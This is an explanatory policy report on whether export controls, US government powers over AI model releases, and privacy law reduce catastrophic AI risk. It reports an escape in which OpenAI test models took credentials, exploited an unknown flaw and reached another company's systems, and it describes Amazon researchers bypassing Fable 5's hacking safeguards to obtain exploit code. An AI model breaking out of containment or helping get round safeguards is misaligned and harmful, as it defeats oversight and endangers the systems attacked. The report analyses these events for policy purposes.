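When enmity is complete, the leader can raise its safety level to match its lead without falling behind. A lead of 0.3 means a 0.7 chance of disaster, and widening the lead to 0.6 cuts the chance to 0.4.

Halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead does: with a lead of 0.3, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 also cuts the chance of disaster from 0.7 to 0.4. A policy that doubles both the lead and the enmity leaves that chance unchanged. In this model, export controls therefore reduce risk only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase the enmity.

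Fewer teams are usually safer too. With full information, complete enmity and μ = 1, the average chance of disaster is five in six with five teams and two in three with two. It falls to one in two if the two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take risks.

In the model, the leader can use its advantage only to be safer, whereas a real company can also use a lead to earn money or extend the lead. With full information, the leader's choice in the model depends only on the gap between first and second place. The leading company's closest rival is normally another American company, so controls on China that slowed the team in fourth place would not change that choice.

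### When a lead makes things worse

Later models give less support to the idea that a wider gap is safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a dangerous technology now or wait until they understand it better. If hostility is moderate, or the lagging state is not very capable, that state waits unless it catches up. If hostility is high and the lagging state is fairly capable, it risks deploying early, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. China, roughly half a year behind and under American restrictions, looks more like the second case. On this account, controls that anger a rival but are too leaky to disable it may be the worst choice.

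The same paper finds that making a technology safer can backfire, because states then deploy versions they would not otherwise have deployed. Gan finds a milder effect among companies. In Gan's main scenario, doubling the productivity of safety research would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 32 percent if laboratories kept to their old pace. Because they speed up, it falls only to 44 percent.

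There is a little experimental evidence on how being ahead or behind affects people's choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people race in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their chance of a setback at the end. Players tended to choose Unsafe more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. A lead did not lower those odds for a player who had just chosen Unsafe.

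This evidence is suggestive at best. The hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance were not supported, and the effect of a lead was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas a catastrophe would affect everyone. There was stronger evidence that players copied each other, since the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had chosen it.

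The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh wrote two papers on companies that can watch and respond to each other, and they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. The first, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), shows that even a monopolist keeps developing until the proportional gain in profit from going further no longer exceeds the danger, so removing a rival altogether still leaves some risk. It also shows that if stopping is hard to observe and each company strongly suspects that the other will never stop, both race until disaster strikes.

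*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is more encouraging about leads. It finds that when disaster is likely enough, the leading company advances a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either the research or its rival catches up. A slower rival would presumably allow a longer pause, though both companies in the model have the same top speed. Pausing is harder to sustain when companies hide their capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capabilities increased the risk, but the teams in their model choose a safety level only once and cannot reward a rival for slowing down.

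*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents the bleakest of these models. In it, players see no value in waiting because they fear coming second, and they race however large the shared catastrophe would be. All these results depend on assumed payoffs, so they cannot establish what American and Chinese developers will do. But they show that the effect of a lead depends on hostility and trust, which export controls also affect.

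### What people predicted in 2022

People who worried about AI catastrophe anticipated most of this. A week after the first chip rule, *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* (poppinfresh, 2022) started a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can. poppinfresh asked whether the rule would delay Chinese AI by years or decades, and whether it would make war more likely. China would lose less by fighting if it no longer relied on American suppliers. But if the most dangerous moment comes when one power overtakes another, postponing that moment might help.

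One commenter, aogara, expected the rule to slow Chinese AI by a few years but feared that the United States would lose chips as leverage for safety standards. Geoffrey Miller thought the rule would signal to Beijing that it was in an arms race and encourage it to invest more. Thomas Kwa replied to a sceptic that the number of players and how careful they were surely mattered for keeping AI under control. Another commenter, ofer, asked what evidence there was that the Chinese government cared less about existential risk than the American one, "let alone whatever government the US will have after 2024".

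An estimated delay of a few years now looks too high. The worry about leverage did not play out as aogara expected. Washington still had leverage in 2025 and 2026, but it traded chip licences for a share of the revenue rather than safety commitments. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that negotiating over export controls in trade deals endangers the controls' long-term credibility. This weakens the hope that they will one day support a safety agreement.

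The controls have also given Chinese companies a stronger reason to make their own chips. In the 2022 debate, aogara pointed to a language model trained entirely on Chinese chips. Wei Dai answered that the Taiwanese company TSMC had manufactured those chips and would no longer be allowed to make them. Both points still hold to some extent. Huawei now links hundreds of its Ascend chips into one system, the CloudMatrix 384, which China Daily, a state newspaper, says performs as well as Western alternatives. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the controls restrict China's access to technology but speed up its development of its own.

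China would have wanted its own chip industry anyway, since its five-year plans made technological self-reliance a priority well before October 2022. The export controls made that goal more urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers more customers, but the limits on chipmaking machines made the industry harder to build. For catastrophic risk, the concern is mostly that if China eventually builds a complete supply chain of its own, the United States and its allies will no longer be able to use chips to slow Chinese AI or to verify an agreement.

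### Have the controls pushed China towards open weights?

A company that cannot get enough chips to serve its customers can publish its model's weights and let them run the model on their own hardware. Developers who fear losing access to American products have a reason to prefer models they can download and keep. Chip controls could therefore increase both the supply of open weights and the demand for them.

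In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted forks, which are copies users make of other people's projects, in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, the export controls of October 2022 and October 2023, and the revision of December 2024. They used projects unrelated to language models as a comparison.

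Around these events, weekly forks (copies) of language-model projects rose by an average of 0.143 per project in the series that Jin and colleagues associate with China, and by 0.012 in the American series. The difference is about one extra fork of each project every eight weeks. They also found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers shifted, relative to American ones, towards methods that save computing power.

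The GitHub result has a serious weakness because Jin and colleagues inferred users' countries from the time of day. They assigned forks up to hour 17 to China and later ones to the United States. GitHub's public records use universal time, so the "Chinese" window covers 18 of the 24 hours, including the European working day and the morning on the US east coast. A longer window would show a bigger rise in absolute numbers. If forks were spread evenly over the day, the longer window could explain a threefold difference but not a twelvefold one.

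Other events could also explain the timing. DeepSeek published its V3 model on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after the last of the four policy events, and a popular new model would increase copying regardless of the export rules. Jin and colleagues report an association, and their study shows the timing but doesn't establish the cause.

The study is also about copying, but the bigger question for catastrophic risk is why Chinese companies publish their models at all. The chip controls are one of several plausible reasons. As Jin and colleagues note, Chinese policy was promoting open collaboration by 2015, and both governments supported open-source AI before the controls escalated. Publishing also helps a company that is behind win users.

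If the controls caused even part of the shift to open models, they could do a lot of harm, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. The best open models are only about half a year behind the best closed ones at hacking. Slowing Chinese laboratories by a few months may therefore do little to reduce the risk if it also leads them to release their models to everyone.

Gan's model provides a counterargument. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose if they decided together. But as Gan acknowledges, real releases come late and leave out a lot. The model also treats only loss of control as a catastrophe, so it omits the risk of terrorists downloading a published AI model.

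### Cooperation with China

The claim that export controls harm cooperation is partly right. When the American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the American side wanted to discuss extreme risks while the Chinese side wanted relief from export controls. More than two years later, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) noted that there had been no official AI dialogue since. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, welcomed the decision by Presidents Trump and Xi in May 2026 to start a new one. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, also by Xiao, argues that treating every advance in AI as one side's loss makes safety cooperation politically difficult just when it is most necessary.

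Export controls are only one obstacle, though. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also lists hawkish attitudes in both countries and the Trump administration's greater focus on AI's opportunities than on its risks. And the two presidents agreed to talk while the controls were still in force.

American and Chinese researchers have kept in contact better than their governments have. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, researchers from the American Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in March 2026 to compare rules for frontier AI. It helps that most of the organisations that talk to Chinese researchers don't design export controls. But Zilan Qian argued in an essay that Americans damage the cause of AI safety in China by presenting the controls as part of it. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply to that essay,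 accepts that Americans should not expect Chinese researchers to help with policies that leave China on the losing side.

Chinese reactions to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a prominent supporter of chip controls, have varied. When he argued for export controls in early 2025, a Chinese engineer's rebuttal won wide praise, according to Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*. In January 2026 he published a long essay on AI's dangers. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that an influential Chinese account summarised the essay faithfully the next day and called him "gentle and elegant".

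Whether slowing China helps also depends on how careful Chinese developers and officials would be if they were ahead, the question ofer raised. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, quotes Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction in the short or long term. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the experts behind CnAISDA, China's counterpart to Western AI safety institutes, are genuinely concerned about catastrophe and may be influencing the leadership.

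Other signs are less reassuring. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank treats loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considers the danger unlikely in the near term. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* that the Chinese AI community thinks less about self-improving AI and more about practical applications. This focus could lead to fewer precautions, but also to less interest in racing to build the most dangerous systems. None of this shows that a Chinese leader would be clearly more reckless than an American one.

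### Have American developers spent their lead on safety?

In 2025, American officials and companies mostly used the race with China as a reason not to slow down. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and warned in the same speech about authoritarian regimes' use of AI. OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Such arguments can be self-fulfilling, because racing makes opponents more likely to race too (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025).

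This argument persisted in 2025 even though American models were already several months ahead. A longer lead ought to weaken it, because a country that is safely ahead can accept some regulation without falling behind.

Heads of AI companies became more open to slowing down in 2026. At the World Economic Forum in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". By September, several heads of American AI companies were publicly backing a slower pace.

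Their formal commitments are weaker. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal safety controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by an independent board committee. Gan points out that the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI. It may well improve safeguards, but it does not commit companies to giving up any of their lead.

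The reason is probably competition among domestic companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. An American company's competitors include other American companies, which controls on China do not restrain. In Gan's model, if one of three laboratories slows almost to a stop, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on making models stronger only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction if the same restraint applied to all three.

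A lead over China would matter much more if American companies slowed down together, because it would determine how long they could do so without being overtaken. At the racing pace in Gan's model, each month of joint delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by about two percentage points if that probability starts at 75 percent, and by a little over one point if it starts at 25 percent. Three extra months from the export controls might therefore lower it by roughly four to six points, provided the companies actually used them to slow down.

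A joint delay of a year, which is longer than the current lead on most measures, would lower the probability from 75 to 47 percent. At the pace Gan's laboratories would choose together, the most dangerous period would last 69 months instead of 18. Those four extra years are longer than any plausible lead over China, so American companies could keep to that pace only if Chinese developers also slowed down.

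## What did the United States achieve by using security powers on AI models?

Chip controls limit what foreign developers can build. In June 2026 the US government applied the same body of law to a finished American model, and users lost access to it three days after its release. Within weeks the developer had fixed a weakness in its safeguards and promised the government more access for testing. But the weakness had exposed abilities already available from other models, and the government did very little about unreleased models.

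### The tools

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review scheme for AI models. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that officials feared what hackers would do with it. Under the scheme, the director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", whom the government would help choose.

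An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Trump dropped that draft because he thought it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, reportedly helped delay the order and stopped opposing it once the period shrank to 30 days.

The order's stated aims are cybersecurity and American leadership in AI, and it contains nothing about loss of control. But it selects models by what they can do, as a safety-motivated rule would. It rules out any mandatory licence.

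The second tool is an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something the general rules allow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, often before issuing a public rule. The department can send them quickly because the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, do not have to approve them.

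The third is investment review, which lets a government block or undo a foreign purchase of a company.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released its new model on 9 June in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed some of its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). In Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an unnamed official said the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the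 release, without success. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

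The ban on foreigners shut out Americans too, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since export law also counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"). The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that people can open an account with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. By midnight the company had switched off both models for every customer. In Transformer's view, officials knew this would happen and used export law because they wanted the model gone for everyone.

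Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stops the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with the foreign staff of those organisations and of Anthropic. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

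Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, setting aside computing power for government testing, and reporting serious bypasses quickly. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting a common scale for how serious a bypass is. The draft scores a bypass on how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would presumably have scored low, at least on new ability.

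### GPT-5.6 and a secret framework

Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested it.

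OpenAI agreed, and about 20 partners got access on 26 June, according to The Stack. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process keeps the best tools from defenders and should not become the default. The public got the model on 9 July, after what OpenAI called a green light from the government. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made many changes during the talks.

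Officials finished the voluntary framework around the start of August and declined to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described its contents, citing people briefed on it. The framework covers closed models, but not open ones, with "state-of-the-art abilities" and "national security risks", and defines neither phrase clearly. During the 30-day review, a company would have to store the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit near-final models rather than early versions.

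A day later, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering an extension to open models. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed basic uncertainties, such as which models the framework covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments.

Protect Democracy sued over the secrecy on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, as its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes. On 30 October the government said it would withhold all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The framework takes up seven of those pages.

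### Effects on the five risk factors

The table compares the three actions on the five things a policy can change. The entries for the framework are tentative because they are based on leaks.

| | Directive to Anthropic | Limit on GPT-5.6 | Voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of frontier development | Little effect; foreign staff lost two models for two weeks | Delayed public release by 13 days, but not development | Delays release by up to 30 days |
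| Number of actors with the capability | Fell for 19 days | Fell for 13 days | Fewer early users; no limit on open models |
| Racing | Penalised one company and left its rivals free | Put a second company under similar limits | Could ease the rush to release if all the leaders join |
| Safeguards | One bypass closed; more testing promised | Changes made, but the public doesn't know which | Depends on standards that outsiders can't see |
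| Visibility | Better for the government | Better for the government | Better for the government, poor for everyone else |

Safeguards improved, but much of the work would have happened without any government action. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch, and it had been testing models with the government for nearly two years. OpenAI had already used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or roughly a month on 1,000 such chips, to look for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. The directive had more effect on the speed of the fix and on the computing power that Anthropic promised to government testers.

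The value of this added visibility depends on whether officials can use what they see. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares responsibility for the tests, has lost a third of its staff, and the Brennan Center doubts that the Treasury has the expertise to fill the gap. The public may also learn less than before. According to Gizmodo, officials told CAISI, the government's AI testing body, to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. CAISI did publish its joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July.

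### Was the danger already out there?

Anthropic tested other models on the flaws described in the Amazon report. Three of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If that is right, almost everything attackers lost when Fable 5 was taken offline was available elsewhere.

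Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though R Street quotes a security researcher who read the findings and thought they consisted of questions that ordinary defenders would ask. But tests of this kind show only that the abilities displayed in the report were common, not what a skilled attacker might have gotten out of Fable 5 with the same technique and more time. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic itself calls better than any other model's. According to press reports cited in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company that alerted officials feared that the bypass gave access to those abilities.

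A short pause was therefore a defensible choice on what officials knew on 12 June. On what came out later, it prevented little harm.

The recall was possible only because Anthropic keeps the model on its own servers and sells access to it. A letter could not have withdrawn a model whose weights were already public. The framework's exclusion of open models is therefore a large gap, though perhaps an unavoidable one after release. The safeguards of Kimi K3, Moonshot's open model, did not stop it from attempting attacks in the government tests.

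The recall may even have made open models more attractive. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost Fable 5 overnight and had no remedy under their contracts. Its recommendations to such countries include keeping open-weight models in reserve and pooling resources to build regional capability. Strict American controls earlier encouraged foreign competitors in night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption, according to CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, by the former export control official William Reinsch. If AI follows that pattern, a ban that cut off access for 19 days will have slightly increased the number of AI developers over the following years.

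### Models inside the companies

A model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had escaped from a test environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test. Woodward and Rogoyski reject the description of the models as having "gone rogue" and blame the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to seal off the environment. A rule about public release would not have prevented the escape under either explanation.

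The directive to Anthropic affected internal use, but arbitrarily. For two weeks the company's foreign employees needed a licence to use either model, whatever their jobs, while their American colleagues did not. The directive did not restrict the training of a successor.

If the leaks are accurate, the framework goes further and would limit employees' access during the review. But the review begins when a company is preparing to release a model, so the 30 days may never start for a model the company uses only for its own research. The executive order lets developers ask the government about models still under development but doesn't require them to. The order's tests also measure hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at AI research might never qualify for review.

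A company's use of its own models before release matters most for the risk of loss of control. The systems that do the most AI research may be used inside a company for months before the public gets access. Delaying a release by two weeks makes misuse by outsiders a little less likely during those weeks. The delay doesn't limit how the company uses the model in the meantime, and it may free up computing power for research because the company has fewer customers to serve.

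### A security measure or a grudge?

Anthropic and the Pentagon had been in open conflict since February over contract terms that barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic would not drop the terms, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon named the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never applied to an American company. A federal judge concluded that this was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center. The government was still fighting the case that summer.

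So it was natural to suspect that the June directive continued the same dispute. Only Anthropic received a letter, though GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. The letter came without an explanation, and other departments had not reviewed it.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau that administers export controls, gave the government's account at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. His bureau had not done that evaluation, and he pointed to CAISI as the part of the Commerce Department that assesses models. He confirmed that other departments had not conducted a review and that the law did not require one.

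However, Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI supplied the assessment behind the ban, it is hard to see why an emergency order was needed despite these safeguards. The safeguards may have been strong overall but had one worrying weakness, or CAISI may have changed its opinion as it learned more.

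The treatment of OpenAI is the best evidence that officials were really worried about hacking. OpenAI had no comparable dispute with the government and had signed its own contract with the Pentagon for work on classified systems, yet it had to hold back its model two weeks later for a similar reason. The administration also lifted the controls on Anthropic soon after the company fixed the bypass, which would be odd if the aim were retaliation. Anthropic itself called the directive a "misunderstanding".

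But the government sent OpenAI a request and Anthropic an order. The difference might reflect Anthropic's reported refusal to pause, the bad feeling from February, or both. The security concern was probably genuine, and the quarrel may well have affected how harshly the government acted on it.

### The case for a fast, discretionary power

If the bypass had opened up the model's full hacking ability, anyone with an account could have used it that same weekend against hospitals or banks. Officials who wait for proof that a bypass is dangerous may not get it until there is an attack. Writing a regulation takes months, and Congress had passed no law designed for withdrawing a dangerous model. The only other option was to ask Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, which officials say they had already tried. The letter worked within hours. Customers lost access to one product for 19 days,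 and Lutnick could reverse the order as soon as he was satisfied with the fix.

Even when nobody uses it, the power also gives companies that might otherwise skip government testing a reason to take part. Kessler told the hearing that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignore the voluntary route.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it does so under a law with a clear and fair process.

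The main objection is that companies cannot meet a standard they have not been told. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the administration does not seem to know which precautions would satisfy it. This weakens the deterrent that Kessler described. A developer that knew the standard could build the safeguards before launch, but one that has to guess may focus on good relations with officials instead. Anthropic adds that every model on the market has bypasses of some kind, so a rule that withdrew any model with a narrow bypass would stop nearly all releases.

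Critics across the political spectrum call the result de facto licensing, since companies now wait for approval under a scheme that is officially voluntary. The Center for American Progress worries about favouritism, since officials could secretly give one party's committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the other. They could also approve a release by a company in which the president's family has invested while holding back its competitor's.

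Another problem with relying on tips is that a company can now get a competitor's product withdrawn by reporting a bypass to the US government. This gives companies good reason to test each other's models, but little reason to report what they find to the developer first.

The legal basis is also doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown notes that the letter relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but its licence requirement covered all foreigners. The government's published opinions since 2009 had treated remote use of software as outside export control. The pending Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have had that power in June. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. If a court agrees that the department exceeded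 its authority, the government could be unable to use this power when a bypass really is catastrophic.

Most of these faults could be fixed while still letting officials act quickly and explain their decisions within days. Mayer Brown suggests that the department publish the technical features that concern it, using a temporary category that export law already provides for new technologies. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with disclosure and court review afterwards.

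### Blocking purchases: Rain AI and Manus

Investment review is slower and more formal. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment, a group of several departments chaired by the Treasury, conducts it. The committee can demand changes to a deal or advise the president to block it.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States made its best-known intervention in an AI start-up when it forced Prosperity7, a fund belonging to the Saudi state oil company Aramco, to sell its stake in Rain AI. Rain, a Californian company with Sam Altman among its early investors, was designing energy-saving AI chips. Prosperity7 had led an investment in the company in 2022, and news reports revealed the forced sale in late 2023. The sale closed one route by which chip designs might have reached Saudi Arabia or, through it, China. But Rain was still developing its product, so the sale did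 not keep working chips or models from anyone. It had almost no effect on the spread of dangerous capability at the time, and would have become important only if Rain's designs had succeeded.

China used the same kind of power to block an American company's purchase. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, the maker of an AI agent for tasks such as research and programming, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Manus had started in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. The Chinese Commerce Ministry announced a review in January 2026, and in April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the companies to undo it.

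Manus's agent ran on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so Meta was buying a team skilled at turning models into useful agents, not a frontier model. The prohibition kept that team from joining one of the richest American developers, which may have slowed Meta's work on agents a little. It could not withdraw the product, which people outside China were already using, or take back any know-how that had passed to Meta in the four months since the deal was announced. It also kept Manus a separate company, leaving one more developer than there would have been after the merger. Chinese founders who hope for a foreign buyer now have a reason to leave China earlier, before they have built anything Beijing would want to keep.

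## Does privacy law hold back dangerous AI?

Privacy law has delayed some AI products in Europe and changed what companies tell their users, but there is little sign that it has slowed the development of frontier models. It may matter more for safeguards, because a company that wants to catch people misusing its model usually has to keep records about them.

### What the GDPR requires of AI developers

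The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the EU's main privacy law. It covers companies based in the EU and companies elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU. It defines personal data as any information about an identifiable person, which includes much of the text that developers collect from the web.

A developer needs a lawful basis for training on personal data. Nobody can get consent from everyone mentioned on the web, so developers usually claim a "legitimate interest". To rely on this, the developer must have a legitimate purpose and need the data for it, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh its own. Stricter rules apply to health records and other sensitive data.

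People can also ask a company to correct or erase their data. That is simple in a database but hard in a trained model, where one person's data has slightly changed a huge number of parameters and there is no single record to delete. Developers mostly filter the model's answers instead, and leave the data out of the next training run. The right to erasure has encouraged research on "machine unlearning", which tries to remove particular information from a finished model. Safety researchers have since tried the same methods on knowledge about pathogens and hacking, so privacy law may have helped them a little by accident. However, a small amount of further training often brings the knowledge back.

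Regulators can order a company to stop processing personal data, temporarily or for good, and can fine it up to 4 percent of its worldwide revenue. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said they could in some cases order a company to delete a model it had trained unlawfully. Such an order against a frontier model would directly reduce dangerous capability, but in practice regulators have asked for much less.

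### ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Meta

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, was the first to act against a leading chatbot. On 31 March 2023, eleven days after a ChatGPT data breach, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The Garante said it did not want to hamper AI's development (Fortune, 2023).

The conditions for lifting the order, set out in the Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), concerned information and choice. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, rely on consent or legitimate interest for training on users' data, and let people object. It also had to correct false statements about people, or erase them if correction was technically impossible, and ask users their age. By the time ChatGPT returned on 28 April, OpenAI had added an opt-out form, a fuller privacy policy and a way to request erasure. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s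 Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI applied the changes across Europe.

The order did not alter GPT-4 or its release date. OpenAI had launched the model two weeks earlier and kept serving the rest of the world. The order restricted where people could use ChatGPT for four weeks. After that, it led to changes to the sign-up page and kept some Europeans' chats out of later training.

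Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 for training without an adequate legal basis and for failing to inform people properly, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period, which would put that revenue at about $800,000. Threatening to close such a small market gives a regulator little influence over how a company builds its models, though an EU-wide ban would be a much bigger threat.

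A court in Rome annulled Italy's fine against OpenAI on 18 March 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that the court held that Italy had no right to judge the company, but did not find OpenAI innocent. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the European record as one fine and "zero survivors". The Garante also fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million in 2025, but that company doesn't build frontier models.

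Italy moved faster against DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025, the Garante asked the Chinese company what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

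The order affected only DeepSeek's own service. The company had published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January, so Italians could still download the model or use it through another company. The order could even have made misuse harder to detect, since nobody monitors people who run a model on their own computers. But running the model locally served the Garante's aim, which was to keep Italians' data from going to China.

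Meta's case lasted longer and affected training itself. The company planned to start training on European adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts on 26 June 2024. The Vienna privacy group noyb complained to regulators in eleven countries, the Irish regulator asked Meta to wait, and Meta paused the plan on 14 June. Meta then gave users a form to object and began training on 27 May 2025, eleven months late. A German court had refused to block the training a few days earlier.

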